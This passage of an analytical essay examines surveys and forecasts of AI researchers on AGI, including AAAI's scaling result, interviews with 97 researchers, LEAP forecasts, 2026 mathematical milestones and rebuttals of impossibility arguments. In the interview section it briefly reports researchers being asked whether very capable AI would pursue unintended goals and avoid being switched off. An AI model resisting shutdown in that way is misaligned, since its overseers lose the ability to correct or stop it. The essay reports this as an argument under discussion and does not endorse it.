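The 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey. The results come from the 4,260 people who finished it and ticked a consent box, about 4% of those invited. The paper describes its rate as in line with the 8% in Bao's survey of American AI scientists, but Bao counted only people who completed enough of the questionnaire to be useful. On a similar basis, the London rate is closer to half of Bao's.

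With 4,260 answers, the margin of sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points. But a large sample does not reduce non-response bias, and 96% of the people invited are missing from the results. People tired of hearing about AGI may have been less likely to respond. However, the survey covered many subjects, such as training data, regulation and the public's role, so AGI was probably not the reason most people did or didn't take part.

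The sample was also broader than those of the conference surveys, as it included people from other sciences who apply AI and social scientists who study it. Three quarters said their job mostly involved AI. Respondents worked in 92 countries, most commonly the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%), but the survey was available only in English.

### What believers and doubters worry about

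O'Donovan and his colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. They compared the worries of people who thought AGI was inevitable with those of people who didn't.

| Biggest worry | Think AGI is inevitable | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |

("Alignment" means making AI systems pursue what people actually want.) These differences are too large to have appeared by chance, even with so many categories and several ways of dividing the respondents. The gap in worry about hype is about nine times its standard error, and the gap in worry about existential risk is about five times, if the two groups were as common among people who wrote an answer as in the whole sample.

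The first two rows make sense together. People who expect AGI can worry about losing control of it, while people who don't may see the excitement as the danger, because it wastes money and leads people to trust machines they shouldn't. One respondent's main worry was that people take today's AI for intelligent when it is only "a fancy description of various statistical methods". Someone with that low opinion of today's systems could still hold any view about what people might build later.

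The difference in privacy worries is harder to explain. The paper suggests only that how people imagine the future affects their present concerns. Perhaps those who expect very capable machines also expect these machines to be very good at using personal data.

Overall, 5.1% of the written answers named hype. If 2% of believers and 10% of doubters did so, the figure for those who chose "neither" would be roughly 7%. They seem to fall between the two groups, which suggests that many chose "neither" because they were unsure about AGI rather than to hide a firm denial.

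Believers were also significantly more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, even though they were more afraid of catastrophe. Those who wanted speed and those who feared catastrophe could be almost entirely different people, since 95% of believers named something other than existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Belief that AGI is coming apparently goes with stronger feelings in both directions, as it did among the AGI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

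The doubters' lack of fear does not show that they are relieved, and their worry about hype is a complaint about what other people believe. About 1% of the answers expressed the opposite of relief, a fear that progress in AI would stall.

Among all the researchers, believers and doubters together, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% isn't comparable to the 68% of Grace's respondents who were net optimists about HLMI, because it concerns AI in general and includes people who thought the benefits and risks were balanced.

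### The 76% who doubt scaling

In the best-known result of the period, 76% of respondents in AAAI's 2025 report considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

A panel of 24 experienced researchers, led by AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, wrote the report with some outside contributors. The panel included several people who had taken part in the arguments of 2016, among them Etzioni, Russell, Dietterich, Brooks and Stone. AAAI also surveyed its wider community on the report's 17 topics, and 475 people responded. About a fifth were students. A university was the main affiliation of 67%, and a corporate research group that of 19%. Just over half came from North America, with about a fifth each from Asia and Europe.

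The 76% may represent fewer people than the 361 out of 475 that news reports usually imply, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the topic of another chapter of the report, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot's). If as few people chose AGI as chose embodied AI, the 76% would represent about 112 people out of 147. The chapter on embodied AI warns readers to keep this self-selection in mind, and the same warning applies to AGI. People with strong opinions about scaling, for or against, were presumably the most likely to choose the AGI topic.

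All of the researchers who doubt this one route might still expect AGI by another, so 76% is almost useless as an upper limit on the share who think AGI is impossible.

Many of them probably did regard human-level AI as possible. At least 40% of the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 both doubted that scaling would solve everything and saw real progress toward AGI. Among the AAAI respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons at a human level. (Symbolic AI works with explicit facts and rules, as DENDRAL did with chemistry.) In the same group, 47% called it essential for research to focus on human-level reasoning, and another 42% called it valuable. People who thought human-level reasoning was out of reach would be unlikely to give these answers, though it is only one part of human-level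 AI.

The report's chapter on embodied AI takes a position on whether human-level AI is possible. It says that nobody can yet build an agent that performs at a human level across a broad range of tasks, but that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks. It finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to embodied agents that match or exceed human performance. This is the panel members' view, not a survey result, but journalists cited the same report as evidence against AGI.

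Russell, who had accused colleagues of denial for calling superhuman machines probably impossible, is the clearest example of someone who doubts present methods but not the goal. In 2025 he told Live Science that current approaches had a basic flaw because they all train large feedforward circuits, which pass information in one direction, from input to output. He argued that such circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, so they need vast amounts of data and still have gaps. As evidence, he said ordinary players can easily beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

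The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. By early 2025, companies were training models to spend more time and computing power on each question, which the Live Science article described as a promising direction. Respondents might have counted these reasoning models as a scaled-up version of a current approach or as something new. If someone builds AGI from large neural networks with several added techniques, the 76% and their critics could both claim to have been right.

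### From "this way won't work" to "it can't be done"

Most journalists described the question accurately in the body of their articles. The changes usually came in the headlines.

*Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (Ticong, 2025), an article on the technology site eWeek, reported that most researchers doubted current approaches would ever lead to AGI. Its headline, however, stated that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an "Unrealistic Goal". The headline left out the reference to current approaches, which made the researchers seem to doubt AGI itself. It also replaced "unlikely", which could describe a 30% chance, with "unrealistic", which suggests that AGI isn't worth attempting.

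Other outlets kept the focus on methods but made the verdict harsher. Live Science used the phrase "dead end", and Gizmodo used "wrong path". Landymore's *Tip the Scales*, an article for the site Futurism, reported the question correctly, but its headline called the investment a "dead end". These headlines leave open the possibility of reaching AGI another way, but they suggest that present work contributes nothing to it. A respondent could instead have thought that larger models would take researchers most of the way and that one more discovery would be needed for the rest.

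Fortune (2025) reported the result more carefully, alongside a remark by Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). By saying "just", LeCun rejected scaling as a complete plan but left open the possibility that human-level AI could arrive in some other way.

RTInsights covered the same survey under a cheerful headline, *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025). The article reported that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone were not enough to achieve AGI and that most opposed halting AGI research. It was one of the few to point out that the results don't answer "whether AGI is even feasible". Readers could not tell from the headlines alone that eWeek and RTInsights were describing the same 475 people.

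O'Donovan and his colleagues also report that, when asked to choose, 77% of respondents gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. This is a judgment about what researchers should work on. Like the previous result, it could be misread as a judgment about whether AGI is possible. But someone may put AGI second because they think it can't be built, because they fear that it can, or because they expect it to emerge from other work anyway.

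### Ninety-seven conversations

An interviewer can ask a doubter to explain, which isn't possible with a questionnaire. In February and March 2022, an interviewer talked to 97 machine learning researchers about the future of AI, and the AI safety organization Arkose analyzed the transcripts. Ninety-two of the researchers came from lists of papers submitted to NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML in 2021, and five came through recommendations.

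The interviewer first described very general systems, perhaps with the mental abilities to do all current human jobs, such as an AI chief executive or an AI scientist. The interviewer also mentioned the rapid progress since 2012 and acknowledged that researchers might need an entirely new approach. The interviewer then asked whether such systems would ever exist, by any method, and if so when. This wording avoids the main weakness of the AAAI question, because researchers who doubt present methods can still answer yes.

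| Said during the conversation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it will happen | 64 | 66% |
| Both, at different points | 9 | 9% |
| Only that it won't happen | 21 | 22% |
| Neither, or no answer | 3 | 3% |

Between 22% and 31% of the researchers therefore said at some point that AGI would never happen, depending on how one counts the nine who said both. Even the lower figure is far above the 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents who answered "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. Because the sample was small, sampling error alone means that the true share behind the lower figure could be anywhere from 14% to 30% in a similar group.

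The most common reason people gave for saying "never" was that they couldn't see AGI emerging from current progress in AI. The interviewer had invited them to consider any route, but many still judged by current methods. AAAI measured the same doubt, which is much weaker than an argument that no method could ever work. Predicting that AGI won't happen also leaves open whether it is possible.

Four of the nine who changed their answers also said AGI would take more than 200 years, which can be hard to distinguish from "never". For a person in their thirties, there is no practical difference between 300 years and never, and people often say "that will never happen" to mean either. Of the other five, three said 50 to 200 years and two said less than 50.

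Grace and her colleagues drew their 2022 sample from nearly the same pool, and their aggregate forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 37 years. In the interviews, only 23 of the 97 people named a time within 50 years. Adding everyone who gave a very wide range brings the total to 39, or 40%. The two results can be reconciled, because someone who says "50 to 200 years" may still see a 30% chance of it happening sooner than that, and the survey's method counts that 30%. Still, the interviews suggest that researchers were mostly sceptical about AGI in the next 50 years, while the survey suggests that they thought it more likely than not.

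The interviewer also asked what people thought of two arguments for worrying about AI. The first was that very intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they will have reasons to avoid being switched off. People who said AGI would never happen were less likely to accept these arguments. But most of those who rejected at least one argument still expected AGI to arrive, so disbelief in AGI explains only a small part of these researchers' doubt about its dangers. They gave other reasons, such as that developers would test systems before release or that people would monitor them.

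The percentages are less precise than they look. One person did most of the sorting of answers into categories, knowing who had given each answer, and the interviewer only occasionally corrected the results. The researchers interviewed had a median age of about 30, and more than half worked in the United States.

The interviews also covered less ground with people who thought AGI would never happen. Later in the conversation, the interviewer usually asked whether the person might work on making advanced AI safe, but tended to skip the question with this group to avoid frustrating them. Of the 21 who had said only that AGI won't happen, 16 have no recorded answer.

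## 2023 to 2026: expectations compared with what AI then did

In the interviews of early 2022, the most common reason researchers gave for saying AGI would never happen was that they couldn't see it emerging from the AI of the day. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Less than two years earlier, the median researcher in a large survey had expected such a result in about 2054.

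A missed date shows that researchers misjudged the speed of progress. It is evidence against the view that human-level AI is impossible only if that view depends on a claim that machines will fail at some particular task.

### Four milestones

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks as well as HLMI. Each respondent saw four of them, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

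| Task | Year by which researchers saw a 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment processing website from scratch | By 2028 | Reached in 2025 |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model without help | By 2028 | Reached by the end of 2025 |
| Fold laundry | By 2033 | Not reached in the demonstrations of 2024 and 2025 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | After 2033 (2023 survey), about 2054 (2024 survey) | Reached in September 2026 |

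Nobody officially tested the first task, but in 2025 companies such as Replit and Lovable were selling coding agents that built working online shops, with payments, from written instructions. PostTrainBench, a benchmark released in December 2025, tests fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. It gives an AI agent ten hours on one processor to improve a small open model. The agents clearly improved the models, though less than the models' own developers had.

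The laundry task requires folding clothes as quickly and as well as a typical clothing shop employee. In October 2024 the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding clothes from a dryer, but much more slowly than such an employee would.

The mathematical forecast was wrong by far the most. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a date of 2054, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI solved the problem about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow in 2026, 28 years earlier. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which many consider the greatest unsolved problem in mathematics, followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with a model the company had not yet released, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*.

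A researcher with a 50% date of 2054 could still have allowed for an early success. If their forecast followed the gamma curve used earlier for an invented respondent (*k* = 2), they gave the event about a 0.5% chance of happening by September 2026. With a curve that rises fastest at the start (*k* = 1), the chance was about 4%. Even a good forecaster will sometimes see a 4% event happen, but the result should still make us doubt the curve.

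The order of events was as surprising as the speed. The forecast date for AI solving a great mathematical problem, 2054, was later than the 2047 date that respondents to the 2023 survey gave for HLMI. Researchers apparently thought such a problem would be about as hard for a machine as all human job tasks combined. AI solved one while robots were still slow at folding shirts, so the proofs don't show that HLMI has arrived or will arrive soon.

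The definition of "feasible" also makes it easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early. A task that AI has done was feasible by then, and probably had been for some months, but a task it has not done may also be feasible if no large lab has tried it. This matters for laundry, and for odder tasks on the list that have little commercial value.

In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the milestone forecasts from the 2016 survey with events and judged them "just right" overall. Respondents to later surveys were more cautious. Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 forecasts for 18 tasks with newer ones and found that 15 dates had moved later and three earlier. The launch of ChatGPT reversed this trend only slightly, with the forecast dates for 32 repeated tasks moving earlier by an average of one year between 2022 and 2023.

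### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked a larger set of recent forecasts, including his own. He concluded that almost everybody had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months.

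| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
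| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

(The third row uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It expresses the length of a task as the time a human expert would need.)

Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but his two clearly wrong forecasts still greatly underestimated it. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the advance in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

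Todd blames two mistakes for his early misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his estimates halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster trend continued. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. When a score keeps doubling, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks.

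Other evidence supports him on programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts made between November 20 and December 20, 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026. By Todd's figures, AI had reached 53% before 2026 began.

"Almost everyone" is too strong, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored another group's predictions of several benchmark results at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on two other tests, but were 13 percentage points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and 20 points too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench. Their errors were in the same direction as those of Todd's forecasters, but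 far smaller.

Todd's timing also favors his conclusion. He scored the forecasts in October, but many were for the end of 2026. A forecast was already too slow if AI had passed the predicted level, but it couldn't be judged too fast until the year ended. He acknowledges this problem for one forecast, his prediction that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year, which may turn out too high.

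Todd's examples aren't independent either. If the underlying models began improving faster than expected, scores in mathematics, programming and most other tests would rise together, so the five misses may reflect a single mistake. He also chose the examples himself, and in 2025 he had argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030. But he does report where caution was right. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there have been none.

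### The LEAP panel

The forecasts about LiveCodeBench Pro came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Since summer 2025, it has repeatedly asked the same AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists for predictions, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most early forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

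The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is much more optimistic than the forecast of 2054 in AI Impacts' survey. LEAP's target was easier because it counted substantial help, and its panel included people from outside AI research. The median LEAP forecast still left a 40% chance that AI would do neither by 2040.

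The panel's eighth round ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and included a question about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI system on general sale that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a human employee at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
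- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

Nearly every part of the LEAP definition is easier to meet than HLMI, which requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. A system could meet the LEAP definition while being unable to do plumbing and costing four times as much as the lawyer it replaced.

Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, not the chance that it would exist. They then assumed that the panel would agree and estimated the year.

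| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| If so, the middle year | 2050 | 2047 |
| If so, 25% chance by | 2039 | |
| If so, 75% chance by | 2065 | |

The middle year of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it lowers each probability by a fifth, so the chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and reaches 50% in about 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of different answers, but a report that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050 would be about seven years too early.

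The remaining 20% is also the closest the question comes to "never". It is the median expert's probability, not a share of experts, so it doesn't mean that one in five thinks AGI is impossible. It includes the chance that AGI arrives in the 22nd century, that nobody ever builds it, or that it exists but the panel is still debating whether it meets the definition. An expert who thought AGI impossible could have entered 0%, but the median doesn't show how many did.

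The institute has misreported a forecast of the panel's verdict before. In an earlier round, it asked experts what share of panelists would say in 2030 that events most resembled a "rapid" scenario of AI progress, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, as a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out, and then corrected its report. If every expert expected moderate progress, but also expected 23% of their colleagues to misjudge it as rapid, the average answer would be 23% even though nobody thought rapid progress likely.

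LEAP has the advantage of surveying the same people more than once. The institute asked them twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale for technologies that puts electricity, a "technology of the century", at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the averages rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

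In total, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. However, 68% of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

The median expert in this round predicted that, by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. On May 8, three days before the round closed, METR published a result already close to that, 3 hours and 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panelists also gave their AGI dates four months before the Navier-Stokes solution and six months before the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so those dates don't take either result into account.

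### Changes of mind in 2026

Before the proofs, people who work at AI companies had started to say that AI progress surprised them. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. One signer, Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that every few months she was "surprised again and again" by the speed of progress, however often she revised her predictions. Only people who agreed with the statement signed it, so it isn't a survey.

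In November the admissions became blunter. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), whose title quotes one of them, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the next year because AI is speeding up research. Kahn described a "quieter sense of panic" among researchers and safety experts over a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that by October the company's AI research was progressing twice as fast as it otherwise would have, probably because AI was doing much of the work. The true figure could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and Anthropic had restricted what METR could examine and publish.

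In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about this kind of feedback. They presented the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly right. A doubling at one company, where people still direct the work, is far short of that, but it's the kind of early sign we would expect if the argument were right.

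None of this measures how many researchers changed their minds, or whether any of them had thought superintelligence impossible. A researcher who had thought so and then changed their mind would be far more informative, and would presumably have to say which argument for impossibility had failed.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Two recent arguments for impossibility are detailed enough to test in this way. Jobst Landgrebe, an entrepreneur with a scientific training, and the philosopher Barry Smith set out one of them in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They maintain that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons:

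1. Human intelligence is an ability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex system.
2. A complex system constantly takes in energy. Its parts change, as do the ways they affect one another, and its behavior depends on its surroundings and its history.
3. Nobody can write equations that predict such a system accurately. Machine learning can't supply them either, because it extracts patterns from past examples, and a complex system keeps producing situations that don't follow those patterns.
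4. A computer can only run mathematical models.
5. So no computer can match human intelligence.

In the book, subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that fears of a machine takeover are based on a mistake. They offer the public the reassurance that Turing refused to give in 1951 and, unlike the Stanford panel of 2016, they give reasons for it.

Dreyfus had also argued that no fixed description can cover every situation. Landgrebe and Smith extend the point to machines that learn, a case his argument left uncertain. Their argument is weakest in the move from the fourth step to the fifth, because a machine might match what brains achieve by working differently, even if nobody can model a brain. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess without any model of how his neurons worked.

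Landgrebe and Smith can answer that chess has fixed rules, whereas conversation and social life don't. Each remark changes the situation, and the other speaker is a complex system. But people can't predict each other's brains either, and they still talk perfectly well. A good reply only has to be one of many acceptable ones. Landgrebe and Smith would say that people manage this because they are complex systems themselves, while a machine has only its model. Whether a model is enough is then an empirical question.

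The 2019 article *There Is No General AI* predicted in its subtitle that computers "cannot pass the Turing test". In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran that test. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. When the researchers had told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time.

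Landgrebe and Smith had argued more carefully in the article itself that machines can't master dialogue "in its full generality", and five minutes of small talk is far from that. A fairer test of their claim would last months, with a machine as a colleague or friend. But their argument doesn't explain why a machine that passes the short test should fail the longer one, because if conversation keeps departing from the patterns in the training data, the failures should have begun early.

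### A proof that learning human behavior is intractable

The other argument is a formal proof. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, published it with five colleagues in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, but argue that nobody can produce it by training a machine on data, because the training would take impossibly long.

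Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. If the time doubled with each added unit of size, for example, a problem of size 100 would take about 10³⁰ steps. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need 40,000 years.

Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer in a very favorable position. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviors, and *B*ₛ the ones that would be human-like in situation *s*. The engineer needs a program *A*, no longer than some limit, for which

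Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε.

The fraction on the right is the chance of doing something human-like by picking a behavior at random. The program only has to beat that by a small margin, ε. The proof then shows that even this modest goal is out of reach:

1. Suppose the engineer has a method that always finds such a program in a reasonable time, if there is one.
2. Consider a different problem. You receive examples from an unknown source, with a guarantee that either some short program predicts the source perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to decide which is true.
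3. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.
4. Give the examples to the engineer's method, and test the program it produces on new ones. If the program beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If it doesn't, none does.
5. The engineer's method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Almost all experts believe that nothing can, even with the help of random choices, so the method can't exist.

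The fifth step relies on an unproved conjecture, but most of modern cryptography relies on similar ones, and few critics would object to it. Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future will at best be "decoys" that look like human minds but are nothing like them.

### Objections to the proof

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). He objects mainly to the assumption about where the examples come from. In the fourth step, the engineer's method has to cope with examples from any source, including ones a mathematician has designed to be as hard as possible. But the engineer only needs a method that works on human behavior. The proof shows that no method can learn everything quickly, but it doesn't rule out a method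 that can learn human behavior quickly.

Deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is NP-hard, yet chip designers routinely solve such problems with huge numbers of variables, because the formulas they meet have a structure that makes them easier to solve.

The proof does not depend on the examples being human, so it would apply equally if the situations were photographs and the only two behaviors were answering "cat" and "no cat". The same steps would then show that no method can learn to recognize cats better than chance, even though computers have been doing this for years.

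Repairing the proof would require showing that human behavior is itself one of the hard sources. Guerzhoy sees two barriers to this. The first is that it requires an exact definition of "human-like", which nobody has. The second is that every learning system favors some patterns over others, and the patterns it favors may happen to suit human behavior.

A defender of van Rooij and her colleagues could answer that nobody has shown human behavior to be easy to learn from examples either. Even if its origin is simple, it could still be hard to learn. Cryptographers use short programs whose output looks random to anyone without the key, however many examples they see. A defender could add that the proof covers the whole range of human behavior, so success at recognizing cats, or even at conversation, shows little about the rest.

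Both points are fair, but relying on them means abandoning the proof. How much structure human behavior has remains a hard question, and the evidence favors the engineer. Children learn to behave like people from a few years of examples, although evolution has prepared them for it. Language models trained on human writing predict the next word far better than chance. The theorem may be correct as mathematics, but it doesn't establish that human-level AI is intractable.

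Even without this flaw, the theorem would support a weaker claim than strict impossibility. It applies only to learning from data, so it doesn't rule out a machine that copies a brain's structure or one that people design by hand. The paper describes those aims as remote too, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Doing the task and thinking like a person

People who argue that human-level AI is impossible often move between claiming that machines can't do what people do and claiming that they can't do it the way people do, with human thought or understanding. Van Rooij and her colleagues write of "human-like or human-level" cognition, as if the two went together, but the results of 2026 have shown that one can occur without the other. No human had proved the Riemann Hypothesis in more than 160 years of trying, so a machine that proves it is hardly imitating human behavior.

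| What machines supposedly can't do | Bearing of recent results |
|---|---|
| Make major discoveries in mathematics | Refuted by the proofs of 2026 |
| Hold a conversation that passes for human | Refuted for short conversations, open for long acquaintance |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | Still open, with physical work lagging |
| Think by the same processes as people | Untouched |
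| Understand or experience anything | Untouched |

A proof is correct or incorrect regardless of what produced it, so the achievement stands even if the model understood nothing. For the same reason, it can't persuade someone who thinks understanding requires a living body or consciousness that the model understands mathematics. Such a person can say the model only imitates understanding, even if it is better at mathematics than anyone alive.

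AI Impacts defines HLMI only by the tasks machines can do. Someone could accept everything van Rooij and her colleagues say about human cognition and still consistently expect HLMI next year. To justify answering "never", they would need to name some work that machines will always fail to do. Where a survey left AGI undefined, a respondent could reject it on the grounds that machines don't understand as people do, and no proof or benchmark score would give them a reason to change that answer.
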